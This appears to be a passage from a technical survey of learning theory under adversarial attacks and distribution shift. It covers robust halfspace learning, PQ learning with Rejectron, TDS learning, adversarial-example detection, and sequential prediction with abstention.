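The procedure can fail if it picks an example with a wrong label. If the current halfspace makes 1.1 times as many errors as the best one, at least one in eleven of its errors is on an example that the best halfspace gets right. A run that picks only such examples must find a good halfspace within $M$ picks, because the online learner cannot make more than $M$ mistakes on them. Such runs are rare, so the algorithm repeats the procedure and keeps the best result. The number of repetitions is exponential in $M$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, $M$ is of order $1/\gamma^2$, which gives $2^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$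 repetitions. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $M$ is of order $(\log d)/\gamma^2$, which gives $d^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$.

No proper learner can do much better. In the $\ell_2$ case, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound under the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves certain logic puzzles much faster than exhaustive search. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, a similar assumption rules out a running time of the form $d^{\,o(1/\gamma^2)}$, even when multiplied by an arbitrary factor that depends only on $\gamma$. This bound applies only when the learner's radius is very close to $\gamma$, so a faster algorithm may exist for learners that only have to withstand perturbations of, for example, 10% of $\gamma$.

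### Why $\ell_\infty$ attacks are harder

Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the algorithm can reduce the dimension first. The best halfspace keeps most inputs at least $\gamma$ from its boundary, so its weight vector must have a sizable component in the span of the roughly $1/\gamma^2$ directions in which the data vary most. The 2019 algorithm finds these directions and searches only their span, so $d$ does not appear in the exponent of its running time.

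Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the weight vector may depend on a few particular coordinates, which the learner has to find. The proof of the lower bound encodes a puzzle in this choice. The puzzle has $k$ variables, each with many possible values, and a solution assigns them values that agree with one another. Each variable-value pair becomes one input coordinate, and the intended halfspace puts weight $1/k$ on the $k$ coordinates that correspond to a solution.

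Each training example combines many constraints. It merges the weights of values that agree, then sums the results with random signs. Suppose $k=100$ and agreement merges the weights in groups of four. A correct solution then gives 25 merged weights of 0.04, and their sum typically has size $0.04\times\sqrt{25}=0.2$. An assignment without any agreement gives 100 separate weights of 0.01, and the typical sum is 0.1. Correct solutions therefore have larger margins, of order $1/\sqrt k$. Trying all assignments takes time of order $d^{\,k}$, which is $d^{\,1/\gamma^2}$ at this margin, so a learner that ran much faster than this would solve the puzzle much faster than exhaustive search. Earlier proofs used only a few variables per example and obtained margins of order $1/k$, which would give a weaker bound.

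Improper learners can be faster. For the $\ell_2$ case, earlier improper algorithms take time of order $2^{1/\gamma}$, compared with $2^{1/\gamma^2}$ for the proper learner, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. But they need a number of examples exponential in $1/\gamma$, whereas the proper learner needs order $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$. They also bound only the ordinary error of their output, measured against the best robust error of a halfspace, so the output may be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

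Accepting a higher error is another way to save time. If the learner's error can be up to $\alpha$ times the best, the exponent in the running time falls from about $1/\gamma^2$ to $1/(\alpha\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.1$ and $\alpha=5$, it drops from 100 to 4, but if the best halfspace has a robust error of 4%, the learner's error is only guaranteed to be at most 20%.

### Well-behaved inputs

All these bounds hold for the worst input distribution. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, instead assume a log-concave input distribution with light tails and the same variance in every direction, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a cube. The labels may still be arbitrary. Halfspaces are naturally robust to $\ell_2$ attacks under such a distribution, since only a fraction of order $r$ of the inputs lie within distance $r$ of a flat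 boundary.

The best efficient method for ordinary learning in this setting fits a polynomial to the labels and outputs its sign, but this classifier can be fragile. For example, if the polynomial is the product of 100 Gaussian coordinates, an attacker can flip its sign by moving any one coordinate across zero. With a radius of 0.01, the attacker can do this for 55% of inputs, whereas the same radius is enough to flip a halfspace through the origin for only 0.8% of inputs.

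Lange and Vasilyan add three steps to the polynomial method:

1. While fitting the polynomial, they limit how often small random changes to an input alter its value.
2. They turn the polynomial into a classifier by comparing it with a cutoff. No single cutoff is certain to give both low error and low sensitivity, so they divide the inputs into four regions and use a different cutoff in each.
3. For each new input, they estimate how often random perturbations change the label, and they switch the label if this happens too often.

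The resulting classifier has ordinary error within $O(\varepsilon)$ of the best halfspace's error, and at most an $O(r+\varepsilon)$ fraction of inputs lie within distance $r$ of a point where its predicted label changes. The last step resembles the smoothing in perturb-and-smooth, but the first two steps make a guarantee possible when labels are noisy.

The running time is $d^{\,1/\varepsilon^2}$ up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, the same as for the best ordinary learner. It also matches a lower bound for SQ algorithms that learn halfspaces without an attack. Robustness therefore adds almost nothing to the running time in this setting, but the running time is already prohibitive, with an exponent of about 100 for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

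Earlier work had shown that an untrusted company could train a model with hidden weaknesses that no efficient test would detect. Lange and Vasilyan show that the special structure of their classifier lets a user check, for any input, that no perturbation within distance $r$ changes the classifier's output. Under a standard complexity assumption, the check rejects every vulnerable input and rejects only a fraction of order $r+\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The user still has to trust the company about the classifier's accuracy.

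### Learners that call RERM

The learners that achieve the 2026 bounds use RERM as a subroutine, so their running time depends on the number of calls and the time each one takes. For halfspaces without noise, each call is efficient, but a single call is enough because an attack does not increase the VC dimension. With arbitrary noise, exact RERM for halfspaces is intractable. For the signs of quadratic polynomials, it is intractable under $\ell_\infty$ attacks even without noise.

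The task with parity checks shows that, under the assumption about parity with noise, no efficient algorithm can perform RERM for every class. Each set of short checks defines one classifier, and the logarithm of the number of classifiers is polynomial in the length of the strings. By the elimination argument, a polynomial number of examples is enough for RERM to find a robust one. An efficient RERM algorithm for this class would therefore learn the task efficiently, which would contradict the assumption.

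Robust learning can be efficient even when RERM is not, because a learner may avoid RERM. Lange and Vasilyan's learner never searches for the best robust halfspace, yet it matches that halfspace's ordinary error to within order $\varepsilon$. For neural networks, an efficient distribution-free learner is unlikely with or without RERM, because even small networks are hard for SQ algorithms to learn when there is no attack.

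## What can be guaranteed if test inputs are arbitrary?

The guarantees so far rely on a perturbation map that limits how far an attacker can move an input, and many real attackers ignore such limits. For example, spammers may cover part of an explicit image with a large colored rectangle to get it past a filter. Inputs can also change without an attacker, as when a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 receives scans of COVID-19 patients. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the perturbation map. Training inputs come from a distribution $P$, test inputs can be anything, and the same unknown rule $f$ labels both. Unless noted otherwise, $f$ belongs to a known class of VC dimension $d$ and the training labels are correct.

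### Why the learner needs to abstain and to see the test inputs

A learner that must label every input can guarantee nothing about its error rate when test inputs are arbitrary. Inputs far from the training data may have any label. Even near the training data, almost every learned classifier misclassifies some inputs, and an adversary who finds one can submit it every time, making the error rate 100%.

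Abstaining helps only if the learner can identify inputs on which it might be wrong. It could abstain whenever two classifiers in the class fit every training example but disagree on the new input. This rule fails for intervals on a line, where each classifier outputs 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. Suppose every training example has label 0. The true interval may be very short and lie between any two neighboring training inputs, so the learner would abstain on almost every new input, including fresh inputs from $P$. If it answers 0 everywhere instead, the adversary can submit only inputs from the true interval, and every answer is wrong.

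The learner can escape this dilemma by examining the unlabeled test inputs before deciding where to abstain. To cause many errors, the adversary has to place many test inputs between two neighboring training inputs, and the learner can detect such a cluster without labels. An adversary who spreads the inputs out causes few errors. This approach suits systems that process inputs in batches, such as an image filter that reviews each day's uploads, but not learners that must answer inputs one at a time.

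### The definition of PQ learning

A selective classifier consists of a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it answers. It abstains on all other inputs. Two quantities measure its performance:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\,x\in S\ \text{and}\ h(x)\neq f(x)\,],\qquad \mathrm{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[\,x\notin S\,].$$

A PQ learner receives $n$ labeled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabeled inputs from another distribution $Q$. For all $P$ and $Q$ and every $f$ in the class, it must achieve

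$$\Pr\big[\,\mathrm{rej}_P+\mathrm{err}_Q\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge1-\delta.$$

The definition limits errors on $Q$ but abstentions on $P$. No learner can promise few abstentions on $Q$, because $Q$ may consist entirely of inputs unlike anything in the training data. The limit on $P$ rules out the useless learner that always abstains, and it also implies a limit on $Q$ that depends on how much the two distributions differ:

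$$\mathrm{rej}_Q\le\mathrm{rej}_P+|P-Q|_{TV}.$$

The total variation distance $|P-Q|_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. One can draw from $Q$ by drawing from $P$ and replacing the result with probability $|P-Q|_{TV}$. Even if the learner abstains on every replaced input, its abstention rate on $Q$ is at most $|P-Q|_{TV}$ higher than on $P$. For example, if 10% of test inputs come from a new source and the rest from $P$, a learner that abstains on 2% of $P$ abstains on at most 12% of $Q$.

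This bound can be loose. If $P$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $Q$ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, the distance is 0.5. But no input is more than twice as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, so a learner that abstains on 2% of $P$ abstains on at most 4% of $Q$.

Abstentions can fall mostly on people who are underrepresented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases. For example, if a classifier that predicts gender from photographs was trained mostly on light-skinned faces, they recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning at all.

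### Rejectron on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier $h$ by ERM. It then looks for rival classifiers that agree with $h$ on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs, and it abstains wherever it finds such a disagreement. Suppose the ten training inputs are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, all with label 0, and the true interval runs from 0.21 to 0.24. The adversary submits four inputs between 0.220 and 0.223, along with six ordinary ones at 0.08, 0.33, 0.47, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.92. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.2$, the algorithm works as follows:

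1. ERM returns the classifier $h$ that always answers 0, since it fits all ten training examples.
2. Rejectron gives each rival $c$ a score, which is the share of test inputs where $h$ still answers and $c$ disagrees, minus $n+1=11$ times the share of training inputs where they disagree. A single disagreement on the training data costs 1.1, more than a rival can gain on the test inputs. The best rival therefore always fits the training data, which means its interval lies between two neighboring training inputs.
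3. The best rival outputs 1 on, say, the interval from 0.16 to 0.24. It disagrees with $h$ on four of the ten test inputs, so its score is 0.4. This exceeds the tolerance, and Rejectron abstains on that interval from now on.
4. No remaining rival covers more than one test input, so the best score is now 0.1. Rejectron stops and answers 0 everywhere outside the rejected interval.

The algorithm does not learn that the cluster has label 1. It would reject the cluster even if the true label were 0, because the training data do not determine the label.

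An efficient implementation finds the best rival by running ERM on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains 11 copies of each training example with the label from $h$, and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite label. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on this dataset is the rival with the highest score. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

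### Why errors and abstentions are both rare

Rejectron's error on the test batch is at most $\varepsilon$ with certainty. The true rule $f$ is one of the possible rivals in every round, and because it fits the training data, its score is exactly the share of test inputs that $h$ answers wrongly. The algorithm stops only when no rival scores above $\varepsilon$.

For the abstentions, imagine mixing the $n$ training inputs with $n$ fresh inputs from $P$. Rejectron never abstains on a training input. If a given abstention region contains $k$ of the mixed inputs, the chance that all of them are among the fresh ones is at most $2^{-k}$. The classifier $h$ and at most $1/\varepsilon$ rivals determine the region, so by Sauer's lemma there are at most $(2n)^{d(1+1/\varepsilon)}$ possible regions on the mixed inputs. It follows that, with high probability, the learner abstains on at most a fraction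 of about

$$\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{\varepsilon\,n}$$

of the fresh inputs. A smaller tolerance $\varepsilon$ gives fewer errors but more abstentions. Both limits are equal when $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{2d\log_2(2n)/n}$, which is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to a logarithmic factor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for future inputs from $P$ and $Q$.

Intervals have VC dimension $d=2$. With 10,000 training inputs and 10,000 test inputs, the error rate on the test batch and the abstention rate on fresh inputs from $P$ are each at most 7.6% with 95% confidence. With a million of each, both bounds fall to 0.9%. If the test inputs came from $P$, the standard error bound for an ordinary classifier trained on 10,000 examples would be 0.3%.

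### Why the square root is unavoidable

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every $d$ there is a class on which every learner's errors and abstentions sum to at least order $\sqrt{d/n}$. An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the class contains every rule that gives label 1 to at most one input, so $d=1$, and the learner has $n=10{,}000$ training examples. $Q$ is uniform over 100 special inputs, one of which has label 1. $P$ spreads 1% of its probability over these inputs and puts the rest on a single input with label 0.

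Each special input has probability 1 in 10,000 under $P$, so it is missing from the training data 37% of the time. If the input with label 1 is missing, it is one of about 37 unseen special inputs, and the learner cannot tell it from the others. The learner is wrong on 1% of $Q$ if it answers 0 on all of them, and it abstains on 0.37% of $P$ if it abstains on all of them. Both rates are far above $d/n$, which is 0.01%. More test inputs would not help, because the learner has the same problem even if it knows $P$ and $Q$ exactly.

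In this example the adversary chooses $Q$ in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the adversary can choose the test batch after seeing the training data, the learner needs at least order $d/\varepsilon^2$ test inputs as well as order $d/\varepsilon^2$ training examples.

### An adversary who picks the test batch

Rejectron's guarantee also holds against a white-box adversary. The learner first trains $h$, and then nature draws a test batch from $P$. The adversary, who knows the training data, $f$, $h$ and the algorithm, replaces as many of the test inputs as desired. Finally, the learner chooses the set $S$. Because Rejectron is deterministic, the adversary can compute in advance which $S$ the learner will choose for any batch.

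With high probability over the training data and the original batch, the learner errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the altered batch and would abstain on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the original batch, however the adversary replaces inputs. It therefore abstains on few of the inputs that the adversary left unchanged. Both bounds hold regardless of what the adversary knows, because the error bound holds with certainty for every batch and the counting argument for abstentions covers all possible regions at once.

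The adversary may also add training examples, as long as their labels are correct. These examples can only rule out classifiers other than $f$, because $f$ fits all correctly labeled data.

### Label noise

Wrong training labels make the problem much harder, even with unlimited data. Suppose the best classifier in the class has an error of 1% on the training distribution $P$, and a region containing 10% of $P$ is divided into ten parts of equal probability. The true label is 1 in one part and 0 in the other nine, but every training label in the region is 0, so the learner cannot tell which part is different. If $Q$ is uniform over the region, a learner that answers 0 throughout the region is wrong on 10% of $Q$, and a learner that abstains throughout it abstains on 10% of $P$.

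Goldwasser and colleagues prove that noise at level $\eta$ can force the sum of errors and abstentions to be at least $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% for $\eta=1\%$. A version of Rejectron that gives less weight to training disagreements has a guarantee that is also of order $\sqrt\eta$, but with much larger constants. For $\eta=1\%$ on both distributions, it allows about 30% errors on $Q$ and 57% abstentions on $P$ even with unlimited data. The learner also has to know $\eta$ in advance.

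The example relies on wrong labels that all fall in one place. If every label is correct with probability above one half, a learner can first clean the labels with additional examples from $P$ and then run the original algorithm. But the number of additional examples grows with $dn^2$. For intervals with 10% noise and 95% confidence, the formula gives about $10^{11}$ additional examples to clean 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

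### The letter experiments

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and built two test sets, each half made up of fresh lowercase letters. The other half of the natural set consisted of uppercase versions of the same letters. The other half of the adversarial set consisted of thousands of near-copies of misclassified images, one image per letter, with a tiny change to a single pixel in each copy.

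They compared their method with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from the training data alone:

| Test inputs | Abstentions by SelectiveNet | Error rate of SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half uppercase letters | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Half repeated errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet handled the uppercase letters well but failed on the repeated errors, as any method that ignores the test batch would. The paper's method, with a suitable cutoff, had a low error rate and abstained on few lowercase letters on both test sets.

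The experiment used a one-round version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that selects inputs without using the training labels. This method is much simpler than Rejectron. It trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstains on those that are clearly test inputs. Thousands of near-copies of eight images are easy to detect this way, but the experiment does not show how well the method would work against a more careful adversary who repeats many different errors a few times each.

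### A fixed price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the square root by changing what the learner pays for. Each error on the test batch costs 1, and each abstention costs a fixed price $\alpha$, such as the cost of asking a human reviewer. If an adversary alters a share $\gamma$ of a batch from $P$, the average cost is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

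$$\alpha\gamma+\frac{2d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals learned from 10,000 training examples, with a penalty of 0.1 per abstention and 10% of test inputs altered, the loss is at most 1.6% with 95% confidence. Abstaining on the altered inputs accounts for 1%, and the limited training data for the other 0.6%. If the test inputs instead come from a distribution $Q$, a similar bound holds for the expected loss, with $\gamma$ replaced by the total variation distance between $Q$ and the training distribution.

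The algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses its abstentions to minimize the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss it could have if any of these classifiers were the true one. Abstaining on exactly the altered inputs would give a loss of $\alpha\gamma$ plus the errors on the remaining inputs, and VC theory bounds those errors because the remaining inputs come from $P$. The learner doesn't know which inputs the adversary altered, but it does at least as well because it picks the option with the lowest worst-case loss.

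The lower bound for PQ learning doesn't apply because the learner is penalized only for abstaining on inputs in the batch, not for abstaining on other inputs of $P$. In the example with 100 special inputs and a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, answering 0 on every unseen input gives a loss of at most 1%, while abstaining on them gives a loss of about 3.7%. A learner can compare these figures without considering $P$. But the general bound is weak here, allowing a loss of almost 10%, because $P$ and $Q$ barely overlap.

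The same approach works for linear regression, where Kalai and Kanade give a polynomial-time algorithm. For classification, their algorithm and Rejectron both depend on ERM, which is computationally intractable for many simple classes.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), which Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2024, the learner accepts or rejects the entire test set. If it accepts, it outputs a classifier with error at most $\varepsilon$ on $Q$. It must accept with high probability if $P$ and $Q$ are the same, but it may reject after even a slight shift. This seems much easier than PQ learning, because a TDS learner can reject the entire test set even if only 1% of the inputs are unusual.

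In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that the two tasks are nevertheless equally hard, up to polynomial factors in running time, if the learner has to succeed for every training distribution. One direction was known, since any PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner. For the other direction, they turn a TDS learner that uses $m$ test inputs into a PQ learner:

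1. Run the TDS learner. If it accepts, its classifier already has low error on $Q$, and no abstentions are necessary.
2. If it tends to reject, it can tell a batch from $Q$ from a batch from $P$. Replace the inputs of a batch from $P$ with inputs from $Q$ one at a time. The probability of acceptance falls from, say, 99% to 50% over the $m$ replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by $0.49/m$ or more. The learner's response at that position gives a test that distinguishes single inputs slightly better than chance.
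3. Use this weak test to split the inputs into two groups, and run the TDS learner again on each group. Repeating this many times combines the weak tests into a strong one.
4. Stop splitting a group when the TDS learner accepts it or when nearly all its inputs come from only one of the distributions.

The PQ learner abstains on groups that consist almost entirely of inputs from $Q$, which causes few abstentions on $P$. On groups that the TDS learner accepted, it uses the classifier for that group. On groups that consist almost entirely of inputs from $P$, it can give any answer, because few test inputs fall there. Standard boosting would not work here because it reweights the data at each step, so an accepted classifier might be accurate on the reweighted data but not on $Q$.

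The result is mainly useful for proving that TDS learning is hard. Earlier work had shown that efficient PQ learning of basic classes such as halfspaces would give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas (an OR of several ANDs), which is a famous open problem. By the equivalence, the same is true of TDS learning, even if a margin separates the positive and negative examples, although halfspaces are easy to learn without a shift. The conversion requires a lot of computation. It makes on the order of $m^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ successive splits, or several million for $m=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and classifying a new input requires running the TDS learner.

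Klivans and colleagues show that halfspaces become efficiently learnable if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. It uses these labels to estimate the weight vector $w$ of the true halfspace. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the estimate $\hat w$ is within 0.1 of $w$. Then the estimated score $\langle\hat w,x\rangle$ of any input $x$ differs from its true score $\langle w,x\rangle$ by at most 0.1. The learner answers only where the estimated score is at least 0.2 in absolute value. Its answers are always right because the two scores then have the same sign, and it answers every input whose true score is at least 0.3 in absolute value. If too few training inputs have such a large score, the learner first applies a linear transformation that gives a fair share of them a large score, then repeats the procedure on the inputs it has not yet covered.

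### Efficient algorithms for known training distributions

Efficient PQ learning is possible without such queries if the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, even when the test inputs are arbitrary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the fastest known algorithms of this kind for several classes. The method applies if every rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average difference on training inputs is small. Earlier algorithms needed the average squared difference to be small, which can require a much higher degree.

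The algorithm first fits a classifier $\hat f$ to the training data by polynomial regression and then filters the test inputs:

1. It searches for a low-degree polynomial $q$ whose average over the test inputs that $\hat f$ labels 1 is much larger than on the corresponding training inputs.
2. If it finds one, there must be a cutoff that $|q(x)|$ exceeds far more often on test inputs than on training inputs. It abstains on all inputs with label 1 above that cutoff.
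3. It repeats the search, and does the same for inputs that $\hat f$ labels 0, until it finds no such polynomial.

For example, suppose training inputs are standard normal, $\hat f$ answers 1 for positive inputs, and a fifth of the test inputs lie at 10. With $q(x)=x^2$, the average of $\hat f(x)\,q(x)$ is 0.5 on training inputs but about 20 on test inputs. A cutoff of 25 removes every input above 5, including all the outliers but fewer than one in a million training inputs. Each step removes many more test inputs than training inputs, so the total number of abstentions on $P$ stays small.

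The next table gives the running time for inputs with $N$ coordinates and constant error and abstention rates:

| Class | Training inputs | Earlier algorithms | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of polynomials of constant degree | Gaussian | exponential in a power of $N$ | polynomial in $N$ |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave | none | polynomial in $N$ |
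| DNF formulas with $s$ terms | Random bits | $N^{\sqrt s}$, up to logarithms in the exponent | $N^{O(\log^2 s)}$ |

For DNF formulas, this running time nearly matches the best known for ordinary learning on random bits. It is far from practical, since the exponent is in the hundreds for a formula with a million terms.

The algorithm also tolerates noisy labels, with better constants than Rejectron's. If the best classifier in the class has an error of 1% on the training data and none on the test data, and the learner may abstain on a share $\rho$ of the training inputs, its test error is at most about $0.02/\rho$. At $\rho=14\%$, the limits on test error and abstentions are both about 14%, compared with 28% and 57% for Rejectron under the same noise. The comparison unfairly favors the newer algorithm, because only Rejectron's guarantee holds for every training distribution.

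### Knowing when to stop

In sequential tasks such as driving, a single wrong action can lead to states that the training data never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's behavior. The learner sees the expert's states and actions in a training environment. In the test environment, where actions may have different effects, it sees only the states the expert visits, as in dashcam footage without steering data. The learner may stop at any point, but it should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

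The simplest approach is to run Rejectron separately at each time step. But the small error probabilities add up over the sequence, so the number of demonstrations has to grow with the square of the number of steps. For example, 100 steps require about 10,000 times as many demonstrations as one step.

Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, removes this factor for deterministic experts when the total cost of a run is limited. It trains one policy on the demonstrations and selects a small group of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. The learner follows its own policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops. This works only if some validator disagrees by the time the learner's policy first departs from the expert's.

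About 100 validators are enough to ensure this on about 99% of the test sequences. Suppose someone draws the true expert and 100 validators at random from the same distribution over policies. By symmetry, the expert is the first of the 101 to disagree with the learner's policy with probability at most 1/101. A game-theoretic argument then shows that some way of choosing validators works equally well for any expert that fits the demonstrations. The learner needs on the order of $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class.

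Learning from experts who act partly at random requires at least order $1/\varepsilon^3$ demonstrations, even with a single step. The method also requires that an expert has already acted in the test environment, so it doesn't help in conditions that no one has encountered.

### Detecting small perturbations

Abstaining helps a classifier much less if the attacker can only make small perturbations. A robust detector answers correctly on unaltered inputs, and either answers correctly or abstains on every input within the attack radius. Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that a robust detector for radius $r$ can be converted into a robust classifier for radius $r/2$ that never abstains and has the same error.

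The classifier searches all points within $r/2$ of its input $z$ for one on which the detector answers, and gives that answer. If $z$ is within $r/2$ of an original input $x$, the search succeeds because the detector answers on $x$. Any point the search finds is within $r/2$ of $z$ and so within $r$ of $x$, where all the detector's answers are correct.

The search makes the classifier too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search radius of 4/255, it has to check up to $9^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{2931}$. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that detection is computationally easier than classification, but it does rule out any large statistical advantage, since a detector needs at least as much data as a classifier for half the radius.

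The conversion can also be used to check published claims. A claim of 90% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at radius 16/255 would imply a classifier, too slow to run, with 90% robust accuracy at radius 8/255, where the 2024 record was about 74%. Tramèr found that 11 of 13 published detector claims implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, which suggests that the evaluations had used weak attacks.

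Rejectron is not a robust detector in this sense, because it chooses the set $S$ of inputs it will answer on only after the attacker has submitted the batch. An attacker who knows $S$ can search it for new errors, and the guarantee doesn't cover inputs chosen that way. The guarantee also allows the learner to abstain on everything if the attacker changes every image slightly, since the total variation distance between the original and altered images can then be 1.

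## What if the adversary adapts while the system is in use?

Rejectron needs a whole batch of test inputs before it answers any of them. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies the sequential counterpart of PQ learning, in which inputs arrive one at a time and the attacker can react to every answer. In this section, $d$ is again the VC dimension.

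### One input at a time

At the start, the adversary fixes a distribution $\mu$ of clean inputs and a true rule from a class that the learner knows. Each of $T$ rounds then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input.
2. If so, it may choose any input at all. If not, nature draws a clean input from $\mu$.
3. The learner answers 0 or 1, or abstains, without knowing where the input came from.
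4. The learner receives the true label of the input.

The learner's error includes mistakes on all rounds but abstentions only on clean ones. If abstentions on injected inputs also counted, the adversary could raise the learner's error just by injecting more. Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that the learner can't compute its own abstention error, because it never finds out which rounds were clean.

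Each injected input gets its own true label, as in the exact-in-the-ball definition, and there is no perturbation map. The learner also trains on the injected inputs, so an attack can affect both the current answer and later ones.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take and starts computing ahead. A correct guess saves time and a wrong one wastes work, but the processor can instead wait until the right branch is known. The owner wants ordinary programs to run fast but loses nothing if the processor waits on branches that an attacker designed to fool it.

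### Why thresholds become learnable

A learner that cannot abstain cannot learn even thresholds on a line in a fully adversarial stream. Suppose the true threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the adversary always submits the midpoint of the interval that could still contain it. Each label is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of earlier rounds, so every learner gets half of the rounds wrong on average. The Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force, is infinite for thresholds, although their VC dimension is 1.

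A learner that may abstain can choose to answer only when all thresholds that fit the labels so far agree, so it never makes a mistake. It abstains on the $n$-th clean input only if that input is closer to the true threshold than any earlier clean input on the same side. The $n$ clean inputs are equally likely to have arrived in any order, so this happens with probability at most $2/n$. Over a million rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most about 28. Injected inputs carry true labels, so they can only narrow the interval where the learner abstains. The adversary can choose when clean inputs arrive but not what they are, so the argument also holds against an adversary who reacts to the learner.

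As in the batch setting, this cautious rule can abstain on almost every input when the class consists of intervals. A better rule risks a single mistake. If the nearest earlier inputs on both sides have the same label, the learner gives that label, and otherwise it abstains. The first input from inside the interval may cause a mistake, but it also reveals where the interval is, which prevents a second one. At most six of the first $n$ clean inputs could trigger an abstention if they came last: the two outermost ones and the two nearest each end of the interval. Summed over a million rounds, this gives fewer than 80 clean abstentions on average.

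### Measuring what a mistake teaches

To extend this idea to every class of finite VC dimension, Goel and colleagues first assume that the learner knows $\mu$. Replacing the class with a finite list of rules that approximate it well on clean inputs is not enough, because the adversary can inject inputs on which the list approximates the true rule badly, possibly leaving no rule on the list that fits all the labels.

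Instead, their learner tracks how much uncertainty remains. Let $V$ be the set of rules that are still possible, and let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh clean inputs, meaning that it can label them in every possible way. When an input $x$ arrives, it splits $V$ into $V_0$, the rules that give $x$ the label 0, and $V_1$, the rules that give it the label 1. If both parts shatter the same $k$ inputs, then $V$ shatters those inputs together with $x$. It follows that

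$$\rho_k(V_0)+\rho_k(V_1)\le\rho_k(V)+\sigma_k(x),$$

where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the probability that $V$ shatters $x$ together with $k$ fresh clean inputs. For a clean $x$, the average of $\sigma_k(x)$ is $\rho_{k+1}(V)$. If $\rho_{k+1}(V)$ is much smaller than $\rho_k(V)$, a clean input therefore rarely leaves both parts large.

The 2023 learner starts with $k=d$. Each new input splits $V$ into two parts, one for each label. The learner abstains if both parts keep at least 60% of $\rho_k(V)$, and otherwise it predicts the label of the part with the larger $\rho_k$. A mistake leaves only the other part, so $\rho_k$ falls by at least 40%. Once $\rho_k$ drops to $T^{-k}$, the learner moves on to $k-1$. It makes at most order $k\log T$ mistakes at each level and order $d^2\log T$ in total, and the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most $6d$.

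### One potential for all levels

Blanchard and colleagues avoid starting a new count at every level by combining all the shattering probabilities into one potential:

$$\Theta_\beta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V),$$

where $\rho_0(V)=1$ as long as some rule remains. Their learner abstains if $\Theta_\beta(V_0)$ and $\Theta_\beta(V_1)$ both exceed three quarters of $\Theta_\beta(V)$. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger potential. The two error bounds follow in a few steps:

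- A mistake removes at least a quarter of the potential. The potential starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, because the true rule always remains. The number of mistakes is therefore at most $d\ln(1+\beta)/\ln(4/3)$.
- When the learner abstains, the two potentials add up to more than $\frac32\Theta_\beta(V)$, so the terms $\beta^k\sigma_k(x)$ must add up to more than $\frac12\Theta_\beta(V)$. For a clean input, their average sum is only $\sum_k\beta^k\rho_{k+1}(V)\le\Theta_\beta(V)/\beta$. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most $2/\beta$.

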